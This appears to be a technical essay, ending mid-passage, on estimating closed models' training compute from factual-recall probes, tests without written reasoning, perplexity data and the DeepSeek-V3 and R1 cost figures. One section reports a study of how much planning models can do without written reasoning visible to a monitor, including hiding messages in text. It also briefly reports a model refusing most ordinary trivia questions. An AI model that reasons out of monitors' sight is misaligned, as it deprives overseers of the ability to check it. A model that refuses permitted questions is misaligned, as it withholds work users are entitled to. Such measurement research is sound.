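Gekhman and colleagues found two mechanisms by which reasoning raises factual recall in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first is extra computation. They replaced the model's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length, before having it answer. Single-attempt accuracy was 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, compared with 20.6% with thinking off, and 55.4% on EntityQuestions, compared with 45.7%. Using the phrase only once helped less, so the extra tokens improved recall even though they were meaningless.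 On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

The second mechanism is priming by related facts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning, deleted any statement that revealed the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with thinking off. This recovered most of the gain from thinking and worked considerably better than filler of the same length. In one case the model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal until it had a list of the first nine.

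Priming can also mislead a model when the facts it recalls are invented. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of reasoning traces with only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one invented fact. Part of that gap arises because models invent more facts on hard questions, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared traces for the same question.

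### Stored facts and recalled facts

Thinking can only help a model retrieve a fact it has stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to measure storage and retrieval separately, using 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

The storage test had two tasks, both with thinking off. The model was given the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, then either had to continue the text or answer a question about the fact. Each model made eight attempts at each task. A fact counted as encoded, meaning stored, if more than half of the gradable answers were right on either task. The retrieval test had four questions, which the model answered without the article. Two followed the article's order (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two reversed it (which band played its first gig there?). A model counted as knowing the fact only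 if it passed all four.

GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them without thinking. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but didn't directly know, compared with at most about 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. This is good evidence that thinking mainly helps retrieval.

The gap between storage and recall depends partly on how they are defined, because passing one of two tasks is much easier than passing all four. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the questions followed the article's order and 74% when they reversed it. Applying the looser standard to recall would therefore make its failures look considerably rarer.

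Comparing well-known and little-known facts avoids most of this problem, because the definitions are the same for both. These are the figures for Gemini 3 Pro, with Wikipedia page views as the measure of how well known a fact is:

| | Most-viewed fifth of pages | Least-viewed fifth of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled without thinking (share of encoded facts) | 84.6% | 63.3% |
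| Recalled with thinking (share of encoded facts) | 95.9% | 83.4% |

The model stores nearly all the little-known facts but produces them much less reliably than well-known ones, and thinking closes a good part of this gap. An ordinary question-and-answer test would therefore understate what the model stores, by different amounts for different facts.

### What thinking does to size estimates

The first version of Li's probe study estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at 2.4 trillion parameters when the model answered without thinking and 5.3 trillion when it answered with thinking. This 2.2-fold gap shrank to 1.2-fold when the two outside researchers removed the scoring floor and the faulty questions. The estimates in Li's revision are also close, at about 1.3 and 1.6 trillion.

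The revision compares 30 pairs of thinking and non-thinking versions. Thinking raised the score in 18 of them, and the average change across all pairs was a gain of 2.3 points. On Li's line, that gain makes a model look about 1.4 times larger, which is less than the method's typical error. But the changes ranged from a loss of 11.0 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would make it look five times smaller, to a gain of 17.3 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which would make it look 12 times larger.

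For V4 Pro, the thinking score gives the better estimate, about 2.2 trillion parameters, which is fairly close to the true 1.6 trillion. So switching thinking off doesn't always make the estimate more reliable.

The direction of the effect can even depend on the scoring rule. For xAI's Grok 4.20, thinking made the estimate 3.9 times larger in the outside researchers' analysis, which deducted a point for each wrong answer. In Li's revision, which did not penalize wrong answers, thinking lowered the model's score. Li suspects that some models refuse more often when they think. That would explain both results, because replacing a wrong guess with a refusal raises the score only if wrong guesses lose points.

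Thinking helped most on Li's third and fourth tiers and not at all on the seventh, the most obscure. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking helps most with little-known facts, but the facts they tested are less obscure than Li's hardest ones. Even the least-viewed Wikipedia pages in their sample are well within what a large model stores, while the answers to many of Li's hardest questions probably aren't stored at all. The sixth tier is less clear-cut, since V4 Pro's score there rose from 16.5% to 46.4% with thinking.

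### Post-training can change recall with thinking off

Switching thinking off doesn't undo the effects of RL. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) ran RL on factual questions and had the models answer without written reasoning. They removed every test question about a fact in the training set. Accuracy still rose, with an average relative increase of about 27% across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three question sets.

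The results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family should worry anyone who estimates size from recall. These are the percentages correct on Natural Questions, which consists of real Google queries:

| Model size (parameters) | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 21.4 | 34.1 |
| 14 billion | 25.2 | 41.9 |
| 32 billion | 27.9 | 42.1 |
| 72 billion | 34.6 | 49.6 |

After RL, the 7-billion-parameter model scored almost as well as the 72-billion-parameter model had before RL. An investigator who compared it with reference models that hadn't had this training would overestimate its size about tenfold. The training used at most 10,000 questions, so a developer could do it cheaply.

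RL seems to have made stored facts easier to retrieve, not added new ones. The gap between the models before and after RL was substantially smaller at 256 attempts per question, much as it is in mathematics. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea by training Qwen3-8B on facts that it couldn't recall and that never appeared in a large sample of web text. They then measured its accuracy on different facts, which were common in that text but which the model had failed to produce in three tries. Accuracy rose from 0% to 10.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reached only 1%, so luck on another try explains little of the gain.

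So far, this kind of training has barely improved recall of obscure facts. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, scores on SimpleQA stayed at about 4–5% whatever the training method. When Ma and Hewitt trained gpt-oss-20b to reason about trivia, its score rose 9.9 points on TriviaQA but only 0.6 on SimpleQA. But these small models could answer almost none of the SimpleQA questions before training, and Yang and colleagues think RL failed there because there were so few correct answers to reward.

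Other kinds of post-training lower recall. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) compared how well base models and their instruction-tuned versions recalled the areas of lakes, countries and other places. The base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B got 88% right by completing sentences such as "The total area of Vygozero is", while the tuned version got 58% with the same prompts. The gap was only 8 points for Gemma 2 27B, so the loss depends on the particular tuning run, which outsiders can't inspect.

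Refusals can distort size estimates even more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on Li's probes and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On Li's line, these scores correspond to 1.1 trillion and about 50 billion parameters. Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the fifth-tier questions, while 3.7 Sonnet refused only 15%. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Sonnet 4 still stores those facts, but a twentyfold cut in size seems very unlikely.

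There is little evidence on distillation. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues tested several versions of Qwen2.5-32B on the meanings of medical codes, asking for direct answers. The base model scored 22.1%, a version distilled from DeepSeek's R1 scored 37.5%, the ordinary instruction-tuned version 37.9% and the reasoning version 48.2%. So distillation raised recall, but no more than ordinary tuning did. The distilled model often wrote "wait", as R1 does when it changes course, but then kept its first guess. A distilled model might learn new facts from its teacher's outputs, which would make it look larger than it is, but this comparison can't show whether that happened.

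### Running a recall test on a closed model

To measure storage, an investigator should switch thinking off for both the suspect model and the reference models. Otherwise the estimate depends on how much each model thinks and how much it benefits. Repeating the test with thinking on is still worthwhile. For V4 Pro, the twelvefold difference between the two estimates would have been a clear warning not to trust the lower one.

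The prompt should also recreate the context in which the fact probably appeared in the training data, as Calderon and colleagues' storage test does with passages of a median length of about 100 words. This removes much of the difference between models that are good and bad at retrieval. It may also reduce refusals, since refusals, half-right answers and other ungradable responses together made up less than 5% of the total in their study. However, they didn't test any Claude models, and they left ungradable responses out of the score. For a model that refuses often, leaving them out would create the opposite error, because a model that answers only when its confidence is high would look larger than it is.

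The facts also need to be rare. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that models failed to encode fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. That is about 43 points per tenfold increase in size, nearly three times the slope of Li's line, so the storage test separates small models very well. But at that rate, no unencoded facts would be left at around 90 billion parameters. The strongest models encode 95–98% of the facts, so even the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages is too easy for them.

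Rare facts are harder to pair with their original context. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because developers almost certainly train on it, but for a fact that appears on only a few web pages, the investigator would have to guess which page the developer used. Li's line comes from direct questions, so it can't simply be reused for storage tests, and nobody has yet published a size calibration based on storage tests with facts this obscure.

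It is also unclear whether RL would still fail to improve recall of obscure facts in a large model. GPT-5.5 answers 67% of the questions in Li's sixth tier correctly with thinking off, so RL on similar questions would have plenty of correct answers to reward. If meaningless filler improves recall by giving a model more computation, the extra passes through the layers in a looped model might do so too, and switching thinking off wouldn't remove those passes.

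Prompting with the original context may not fully undo the effects of post-training. In Khalil and Mourad's tests, the base Gemma 3 27B gave the right area at least once among its sampled answers for 95% of places, but the tuned version did so for only 69%. Sentence-completion prompts didn't recover the missing answers. Those prompts were single sentences, though, and a full source passage might work better. Olmo 3 would be a good model to test this on because its checkpoints are published.

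## Tests in which the model may not write out its reasoning

An investigator can allow no reasoning tokens at all, rather than a small thinking budget, so that the model has to answer straight away. This removes nearly all the extra inference compute, along with whatever part of RL's benefit comes from using long outputs well. Recall tests already work this way, but the same rule can apply to problems the model has to solve. If the ability that remains comes mostly from pretraining, the resulting score could be a better guide to pretraining compute than an ordinary one.

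A small comparison in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) shows the appeal of these tests. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters scored 91.1% and 93.8% when they could reason in writing. Without written reasoning they scored 23.1% and 39.9%, so the gap between the models grew from about 3 points to 17. If Alibaba trained both on the same number of tokens, the 17-point gap is equivalent to about 25 points per tenfold increase in pretraining compute, about twice the slope of Epoch AI's line for GPQA Diamond.

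The third model in the comparison, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, does not fit the pattern. It scored about 10% without written reasoning, 13 points below the slightly smaller Qwen model. At 25 points per tenfold increase in compute, that gap would look like a threefold difference. One plausible reason, according to the paper, is that Llama's more efficient form of attention passes on less information per token.

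### How long a problem a model can solve unaided

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, is the widest study of this ability ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). They wanted to know how much planning a model could do without leaving written reasoning for a monitor to read. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks that cover mathematics, coding, knowledge, tool use and safety-related skills such as hiding messages in text. The tasks range from questions that need a single token to ones that need several rounds of action. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from reasoning before they answered.

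Ward and colleagues measured the difficulty of each question in two ways. The first was the average time a person needs to solve it with a calculator, pencil and paper. They used recorded times for some benchmarks, small trials for others, and estimates from Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. The second was the number of reasoning tokens OpenAI's o3-mini used in its shortest successful attempt out of eight. They dropped questions that o3-mini never solved.

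For each model they then fitted a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on quick questions to near-certain failure on long ones:

p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^s)

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, t is the time a person takes to solve the question, and s sets how steeply p falls as t increases. The model's time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is 50%. If h were 3 minutes and s were 1, the model would solve 20% of the questions that take a person 12 minutes.

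| | Human solving time | o3-mini's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's horizon | about 3 minutes | about 1,500 tokens |
| Time for the horizon to double | 373 days | 437 days |
| 95% interval for the doubling time | 167–691 days | 341–571 days |

Ward and colleagues calculated the intervals by repeating the analysis 10,000 times on resampled benchmarks, questions and runs. The token interval is narrower partly because it treats o3-mini's token counts as exact, whereas the human-time interval allows for errors in the times. The doubling time stayed roughly the same when they used only questions with measured human times, and when they dropped any single model.

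METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, had earlier estimated a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks on which models could reason in writing. The two trends separate after GPT-4. Ward and colleagues explain this by arguing that most gains since then have come from written reasoning rather than from more thinking within a single pass through the model. The studies also used different tasks, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because even the fastest-growing subject in Ward and colleagues' data had a doubling time of 246 days.

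This is encouraging for checking compute claims, since it suggests that forbidding written reasoning removes much of reasoning models' gains from the scores. But pretraining may not account for all the performance that remains.

### Unwritten ability and pretraining loss

The best evidence for a link to pretraining comes from OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which reports that models are better at reasoning without writing it out when their base models have lower perplexity, which rises and falls with pretraining loss. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong post, collects further evidence and also finds a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the finished model can do without written reasoning.

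Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate log-perplexity, which is the same quantity as the pretraining loss. It is the average, over all tokens in a text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A correct token to which the model gave a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the sum that is averaged, and one to which it gave 90% adds 0.11.

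In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its base models, going back to GPT-3.5, on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed this measure as a common standard for all developers. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures. In their fit, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. This means the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

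If unwritten reasoning follows perplexity, the time horizon should also have started growing faster in 2026. Ward and colleagues' data can't show whether it did, because their newest model, GPT-5.5, came out within about three months of the change.

### From loss to compute

Even if a model's ability without written reasoning revealed its loss exactly, an investigator could not work out its pretraining compute from that alone. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss have similar abilities when the mix of training data is fixed, even if their sizes and designs differ. But it also reports that a better design or training method reaches any given loss with less compute. The data mix also matters, and companies keep theirs secret.

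Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar perplexity. An investigator who used GPT-4.5 as the reference would assign GPT-5.5 the same pretraining compute, even though OpenAI had more than a year to find ways of reaching that loss with less compute. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's graph with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, but OpenAI has published the losses only by date.

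The time-horizon study has the same gap because its trend is also against release date. A rough conversion from release dates to compute shows why this matters. Pretraining compute grew about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT, or about 10,000-fold in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The fitted horizon doubled about four times in those years, or once for each tenfold increase in compute. GPT-5.5 came about three years after GPT-4, enough time for three more doublings. At the same rate, its pretraining would have taken 1,000 times GPT-4's compute, or about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. That is about 40 times the top of the wide range that Li's factual probes suggest for GPT-5.5.

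So if the horizon did keep doubling every year after GPT-4, compute can't have been the only cause. The same problem appears in the perplexity data. Mowshowitz notes that the perplexity of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while the fitted horizon grew more than sixfold.

There are a few ways to reconcile these figures. The horizon may have grown in bursts that a single fitted line smooths over. Post-training alone may have improved the models' ability to answer without written reasoning. Or the perplexity figures may be misleading. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this. OpenAI also concedes that it had little held-out data, and Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape is an artefact of the measurement.

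Comparing GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 would be a good test of the second explanation, because they have about the same perplexity but only GPT-5.5 is a reasoning model. If GPT-5.5 had a much longer horizon without written reasoning, something besides pretraining loss would have to explain the difference.

### What else moves the score

There is some direct evidence that post-training helps a model answer without reasoning first. In chess experiments, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned some models on solutions with written-out reasoning and others on solutions without it. Fine-tuning without the reasoning still raised single-attempt scores at every model size. RL can similarly help with factual questions answered with thinking off, so it would be surprising if it never helped with problems.

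The exact wording of the test also affects scores. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer fairly easy competition problems immediately. It got 45% right, and 51% when the prompt added meaningless text, such as a row of numbers, before the answer. Earlier research had found that models released before 2024 gained nothing from such filler. A test that includes filler, or lets the model write a few harmless words first, would therefore favour newer models for reasons that may have little to do with pretraining compute.

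Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their benchmarks also test factual recall. A model might even have memorised the answers to reasoning questions, but memorisation doesn't seem to have a large effect on GSM8K scores. On GSM-Symbolic, a version of the test with altered problems, written reasoning helped the three open models about as much as it did on GSM8K, and the smaller Qwen model's score without written reasoning fell only from 23% to about 19%.

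Other problems make a model look weaker than it is. Ward and colleagues warn that a reasoning model rarely has to give a short answer at once, so forcing it to do so may understate its ability. A developer that wanted to hide some of its pretraining compute could also deliberately let the model's immediate answers get worse without losing many sales, because customers mostly use reasoning models with reasoning on.

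Recurrent depth has the opposite effect, because a looped model can do more reasoning per token without writing it down. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) gives an algorithm for calculating an upper limit on this hidden step-by-step computation, but it needs the model's architecture, which outsiders don't have for closed models. Outsiders also can't see whether a provider's software turned the reasoning off. Timing offers a partial check, since a one-word answer should begin almost immediately if the model skipped the reasoning.

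### What a proper calibration would need

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* offers a useful way to separate the effect of pretraining from other influences on benchmark scores. It covers 19 open reasoning models, released over 18 months, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's log-perplexity on text written after all the models' training data ended, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. He then used perplexity and release date to predict the finished models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The fit was close (R² = 0.90). At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models improved overall.

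Those scores allowed written reasoning. A calibration for compute checks would use scores without it, and would replace perplexity with known pretraining compute:

log2(horizon) = a + b × log10(C) + c × date

C is pretraining compute in FLOP, b is the number of doublings per tenfold increase in compute, and c is the number of doublings per year from better methods. The test would be most useful if c were close to zero, as it is for obscure facts. If c were close to one, a year-old reference model would be no more useful than it is for mathematics benchmarks.

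The fit needs models with similar compute and different release dates, because otherwise it can't separate b from c. It also needs models that differ mainly in RL, such as Olmo 3 Think 32B and Olmo 3.1, which is the same model with three times as many RL steps. Finally, it needs some reference models near the legal thresholds, which will be the hardest to find. Among the open models with well-documented compute, Llama 3.1 405B was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but it predates reasoning models.

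In their chess study, Shen and colleagues found that, for a given amount of compute, one balance between model size and number of training tokens gave the lowest loss and the best scores. A developer that chose a poor balance would get a worse model for the same FLOP, so the investigator should expect some scatter even among honest developers with identical data. A regulator that can obtain the base model could measure perplexity, as Ivanov did, instead of the horizon, but it would still have to allow for the scatter and the yearly improvement in methods.

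Ward and colleagues describe their tests as cheap to run and offer the questions on request, so testing the open models would be affordable. Getting precise enough results would be harder. If a tenfold increase in compute doubles the horizon, a developer that claimed 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a run of 2 × 10^25 would have a model with a horizon only about 27% longer than expected. Based on the slope between the two Qwen models, that model would score about 9 points higher than expected on GSM8K, which is less than the 13-point gap between the Llama and Qwen models of nearly equal size.

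## The DeepSeek-V3 and R1 cost claims and how they were tested

The best-known dispute over a training-compute claim concerned two models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. V3, released in December 2024, is an ordinary language model, and R1, released on 20 January 2025, is a reasoning model built on it. Outsiders published their own estimates within weeks, and DeepSeek later published figures that can be used to check them.

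### What DeepSeek claimed

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that V3's full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. The training ran on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
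| Further training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek assumed the $2 rental price, so the dollar figures don't show what it paid. The company also said the total covers only the official training run, not earlier research and test runs on designs, algorithms and data.

Cost estimates depend heavily on the assumed price of computation. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict that a model like V3 would take about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to DeepSeek's figure, but put the cost at only $2.9 million because it assumed a lower price for computation. GPU-hours and FLOP are therefore better to test than dollar costs.

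### The reaction in January 2025

R1 scored about as well as OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens for it, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. The US stock market fell sharply, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, and "$6 million" became the headline figure for DeepSeek's spending.

Critics made several accusations, which people often confused with one another. Some said that the $6 million figure left out most of DeepSeek's costs, and others that the company had used chips it was not allowed to buy. Some thought V3 was too good for the compute DeepSeek reported, and some thought DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. These accusations need different evidence, and some could be true even if the GPU-hour figure is correct.

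DeepSeek had a motive to understate its compute. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* notes that a Chinese company under US chip controls would naturally want to show that it can do more with less.

### Checking V3 from its design

The usual counting rule needs the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens. DeepSeek released V3's weights, so anyone can count the parameters. Epoch AI did this from the published configuration file. V3 has 58 mixture-of-experts layers with 256 experts each, and every expert has three matrices of 2,048 × 7,168 numbers. That comes to about 654 billion parameters, nearly all of the 671 billion that DeepSeek reports. Each token passes through only 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, plus one that all tokens share, which leaves 37 billion active parameters. The rule then gives

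6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25. DeepSeek's engineers later published a slightly higher count in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), of about 250 billion FLOP per training token, compared with 222 billion by the rule. That would bring the total to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The extra 13% is probably attention computation that the rule leaves out.

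Outsiders can't check the number of training tokens DeepSeek reported, because the company hasn't published its training data, but the figure is ordinary for the time. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, and the developers of Apertus 70B, a Swiss open model, used about 15 trillion, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026).

### Checking V3 from its hardware

The second check is whether the reported chips could have done that much arithmetic in the reported time. This depends on the chip's peak speed, which is easy to get wrong by a factor of two. Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 3,958 trillion in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise. Those speeds assume sparsity, a feature that skips multiplications by zero and that ordinary pretraining doesn't use. Without it, the speeds are half as high, about 989 trillion and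 1,979 trillion, according to Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*. The H800 has slower links to other chips than the H100 but calculates just as fast.

Pretraining V3 took 2.664 million chip-hours, in which the chips could have done about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP at their 16-bit peak. It used 3.3 × 10^24, so the chips ran at about 35% of their 16-bit peak, or 17% of their 8-bit peak. Either figure is defensible because DeepSeek did part of the arithmetic in 8 bits, but most published comparisons use the 16-bit one.

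In January 2025, Epoch AI calculated that DeepSeek's training ran at 23% of the chips' peak 8-bit speed. It used the peak for the slower PCIe version of the H800, but Zhao and colleagues later said that DeepSeek used the faster version.

If GPUs typically run at 20% to 60% of peak speed, the reported hours imply between 1.9 × 10^24 and 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a range that includes the design figure. An investigator who used Nvidia's headline speed as the peak would get 3.8 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and might conclude that V3 could have crossed the EU's threshold.

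Zhao and colleagues also published DeepSeek's measured training speed, in a table comparing two ways of wiring the chips together. The 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours, which is almost exactly the original claim. In the same table, the chips run at 39% to 44% of their peak 16-bit speed, depending on how one counts attention. All of this comes from DeepSeek, so it shows only that the company's figures are consistent with each other.

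Other companies' runs give a more independent comparison. The table shows the same calculation for two of them, both on chips with the same peak speed as the H800.

| Model | Chip-hours | FLOP (6 × N × D) | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, pretraining | 2.66 million | 3.3 × 10^24 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | 3.8 × 10^25 | 35% |
| Apertus 70B | about 6 million | 6.3 × 10^24 | 29% |

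*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) contrasts V3's 2.788 million chip-hours with Llama's 30.84 million as evidence of the extent to which better methods can replace compute. The table shows that DeepSeek used its chips no more efficiently than Meta did. It used about one-eleventh as many chip-hours because each token passed through about one-eleventh as many parameters.

Epoch AI even found it puzzling that V3 had cost so much, and attributed the cost to communication between chips. Each token's data has to travel to 8 experts in each of 58 layers, and the experts are mostly on different chips. Sending all the tokens' data once would take more than 11 days over the cluster's network, and a complete training step sends data several more times. Without countermeasures, communication alone could have taken longer than the actual training run. DeepSeek ran communication and computation at the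 same time and kept each token's experts on nearby chips.

To reach 10^25 FLOP with this design, DeepSeek would have needed about 45 trillion training tokens. Processing them in the reported GPU-hours would have taken 105% of the chips' peak 16-bit speed. The 8-bit peak would have allowed it, but only at about three times the speed DeepSeek measured. To hide a run of that size, DeepSeek would therefore have had to falsify its GPU-hours as well as its token count. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the method would not catch a company that falsified both figures consistently.

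### Checking R1

DeepSeek's original R1 paper gave no compute figure. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) argued in *DeepSeek Debates*, an article for the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, that DeepSeek left the figure out on purpose because it would show that the company had more chips than it had implied.

Epoch AI estimated the missing figure using details from the paper. It assumed 8,000 RL steps, each with 1,024 questions and 64 answers per question, and an average of 4,000 tokens per answer. That makes about 2 trillion tokens and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly 20% of the compute used to pretrain V3. Epoch AI put the cost of R1 at around $1 million on top of V3. It took the numbers of questions and answers from an earlier DeepSeek project and named them as the biggest uncertainty.

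In September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper, and its supplement, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), gave the actual costs:

| Stage | Chips and time | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner | 512 H800s for 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Making the fine-tuning data | – | 5,000 | $10,000 |
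| R1 | 512 H800s for 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

That is about 5% of V3's GPU-hours. Epoch AI's dollar estimate was a bit more than three times too high, which is fairly good given that it had to be based on another project's settings.

Epoch AI's FLOP estimate was much further off, at 10 to 100 times too high. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or 5.3 million answers, whereas Epoch AI had assumed 524 million. At 4,000 tokens per answer, the run generated about 21 billion tokens and used about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which is 0.2% of V3's pretraining. Even if every answer had reached the maximum length, the run would have used only about 2%.

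The dollar figure was much closer because a second error partly cancelled the first. Epoch AI assumed the chips would run as efficiently in RL as in pretraining. The disclosed hours imply they ran at about 2% of their 16-bit peak if answers averaged 4,000 tokens, or 17% if every answer reached the maximum length.

Waiting for long answers could explain much of this. DeepSeek generated answers in batches of 8,192, and a batch isn't finished until its longest answer is complete. Epoch AI says DeepSeek served R1 to customers at about 50 tokens per second. At that speed, an answer at the first limit of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes, and one at the later limit of 65,536 takes 22 minutes. If at least one answer in every batch ran to the limit, generation alone would have taken about 143 of the 198 hours. This calculation is rough because DeepSeek used a technique that speeds up generation, but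 it makes the reported time believable.

Another company's RL run took a similar amount of chip time. *Buy versus Build an LLM* reports that the RL stage of MiniMax's M1 model used 512 H800s for three weeks, or about 258,000 GPU-hours. M1 has 46 billion active parameters, slightly more than R1.

The correction also affects Epoch AI's forecast that RL would catch up with pretraining by 2026, which took R1 as its starting point. If that starting point was 10 to 100 times too high in FLOP, RL compute growing tenfold every three to five months would take another three to ten months to catch up. Because R1 scored about as well as o1 after so little RL, a high reasoning score is even weaker evidence of heavy compute than it seemed from the 20% figure.

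The $294,000 also excludes the cost of V3, which R1 was built on. DeepSeek says it first ran experiments on a smaller model of 30 billion parameters, using Nvidia A100 chips. The table has no entry for these experiments or for the two reward models that scored answers for helpfulness and safety. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, a Reuters report, gives R1's training time as 80 hours, which leaves out the 198 hours for R1-Zero.

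### Claims about money and chips

The figure that people most often set against DeepSeek's $5.6 million is SemiAnalysis's estimate of $1.6 billion. The two figures measure different things, as do several others from the same debate:

| Figure | Whose figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $294,000 | DeepSeek | Training R1, starting from V3 |
| $5.6 million | DeepSeek | V3's official training run, at rental prices |
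| 2 to 4 times V3's reported compute | Interconnects | Pretraining experiments for V3 |
| About $500 million | Interconnects | Running DeepSeek for a year |
| $944 million | Patel and colleagues | Operating the chip clusters |
| $1.6 billion | Patel and colleagues | Buying the servers |

Patel and colleagues believe that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the H800 and the slower H20. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, which also used them for trading. They compare the $6 million to the price of one part on a product's bill of materials. That is a fair objection to the headlines, but DeepSeek had said much the same in its own report. Interconnects gives the example of the Tülu 3 project, whose team fine-tuned about 1,000 models to settle on a recipe, though only one of those runs would count as the final one.

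The V3 claim and the $1.6 billion fleet estimate could easily both be true, because 2.788 million GPU-hours is only about 56 hours of work for 50,000 chips. But the fleet estimate can't confirm DeepSeek's claim, because a company with that many chips could have trained a much larger model.

Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took between 10% and 23% of research compute at three other companies. If V3's final run took a similar share, DeepSeek's total research compute for the project would have cost roughly $25 million to $58 million at the same rental price. Interconnects' guess implies a total of $17 million to $28 million, including the final run.

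Whether DeepSeek used banned chips is also a separate question. US officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s obtained after export controls began. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. DeepSeek first acknowledged owning A100s in the *Nature* supplement, though Patel and colleagues say that High-Flyer had bought 10,000 of them in 2021, before the restrictions. If DeepSeek had secretly trained V3 on H100s, it might have broken export law, but the compute estimate would barely change because H100s and H800s calculate at the same speed.

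### What the benchmark scores contributed

Epoch AI says that benchmark scores were one reason people doubted the compute figure of 3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3. Llama 3 70B used about twice as much compute as V3 but scored far lower.

The standard check would have raised an alarm. DeepSeek reported a score of 59.1% for V3 on GPQA. On Epoch AI's older slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, that score implies very different amounts of compute depending on the reference model:

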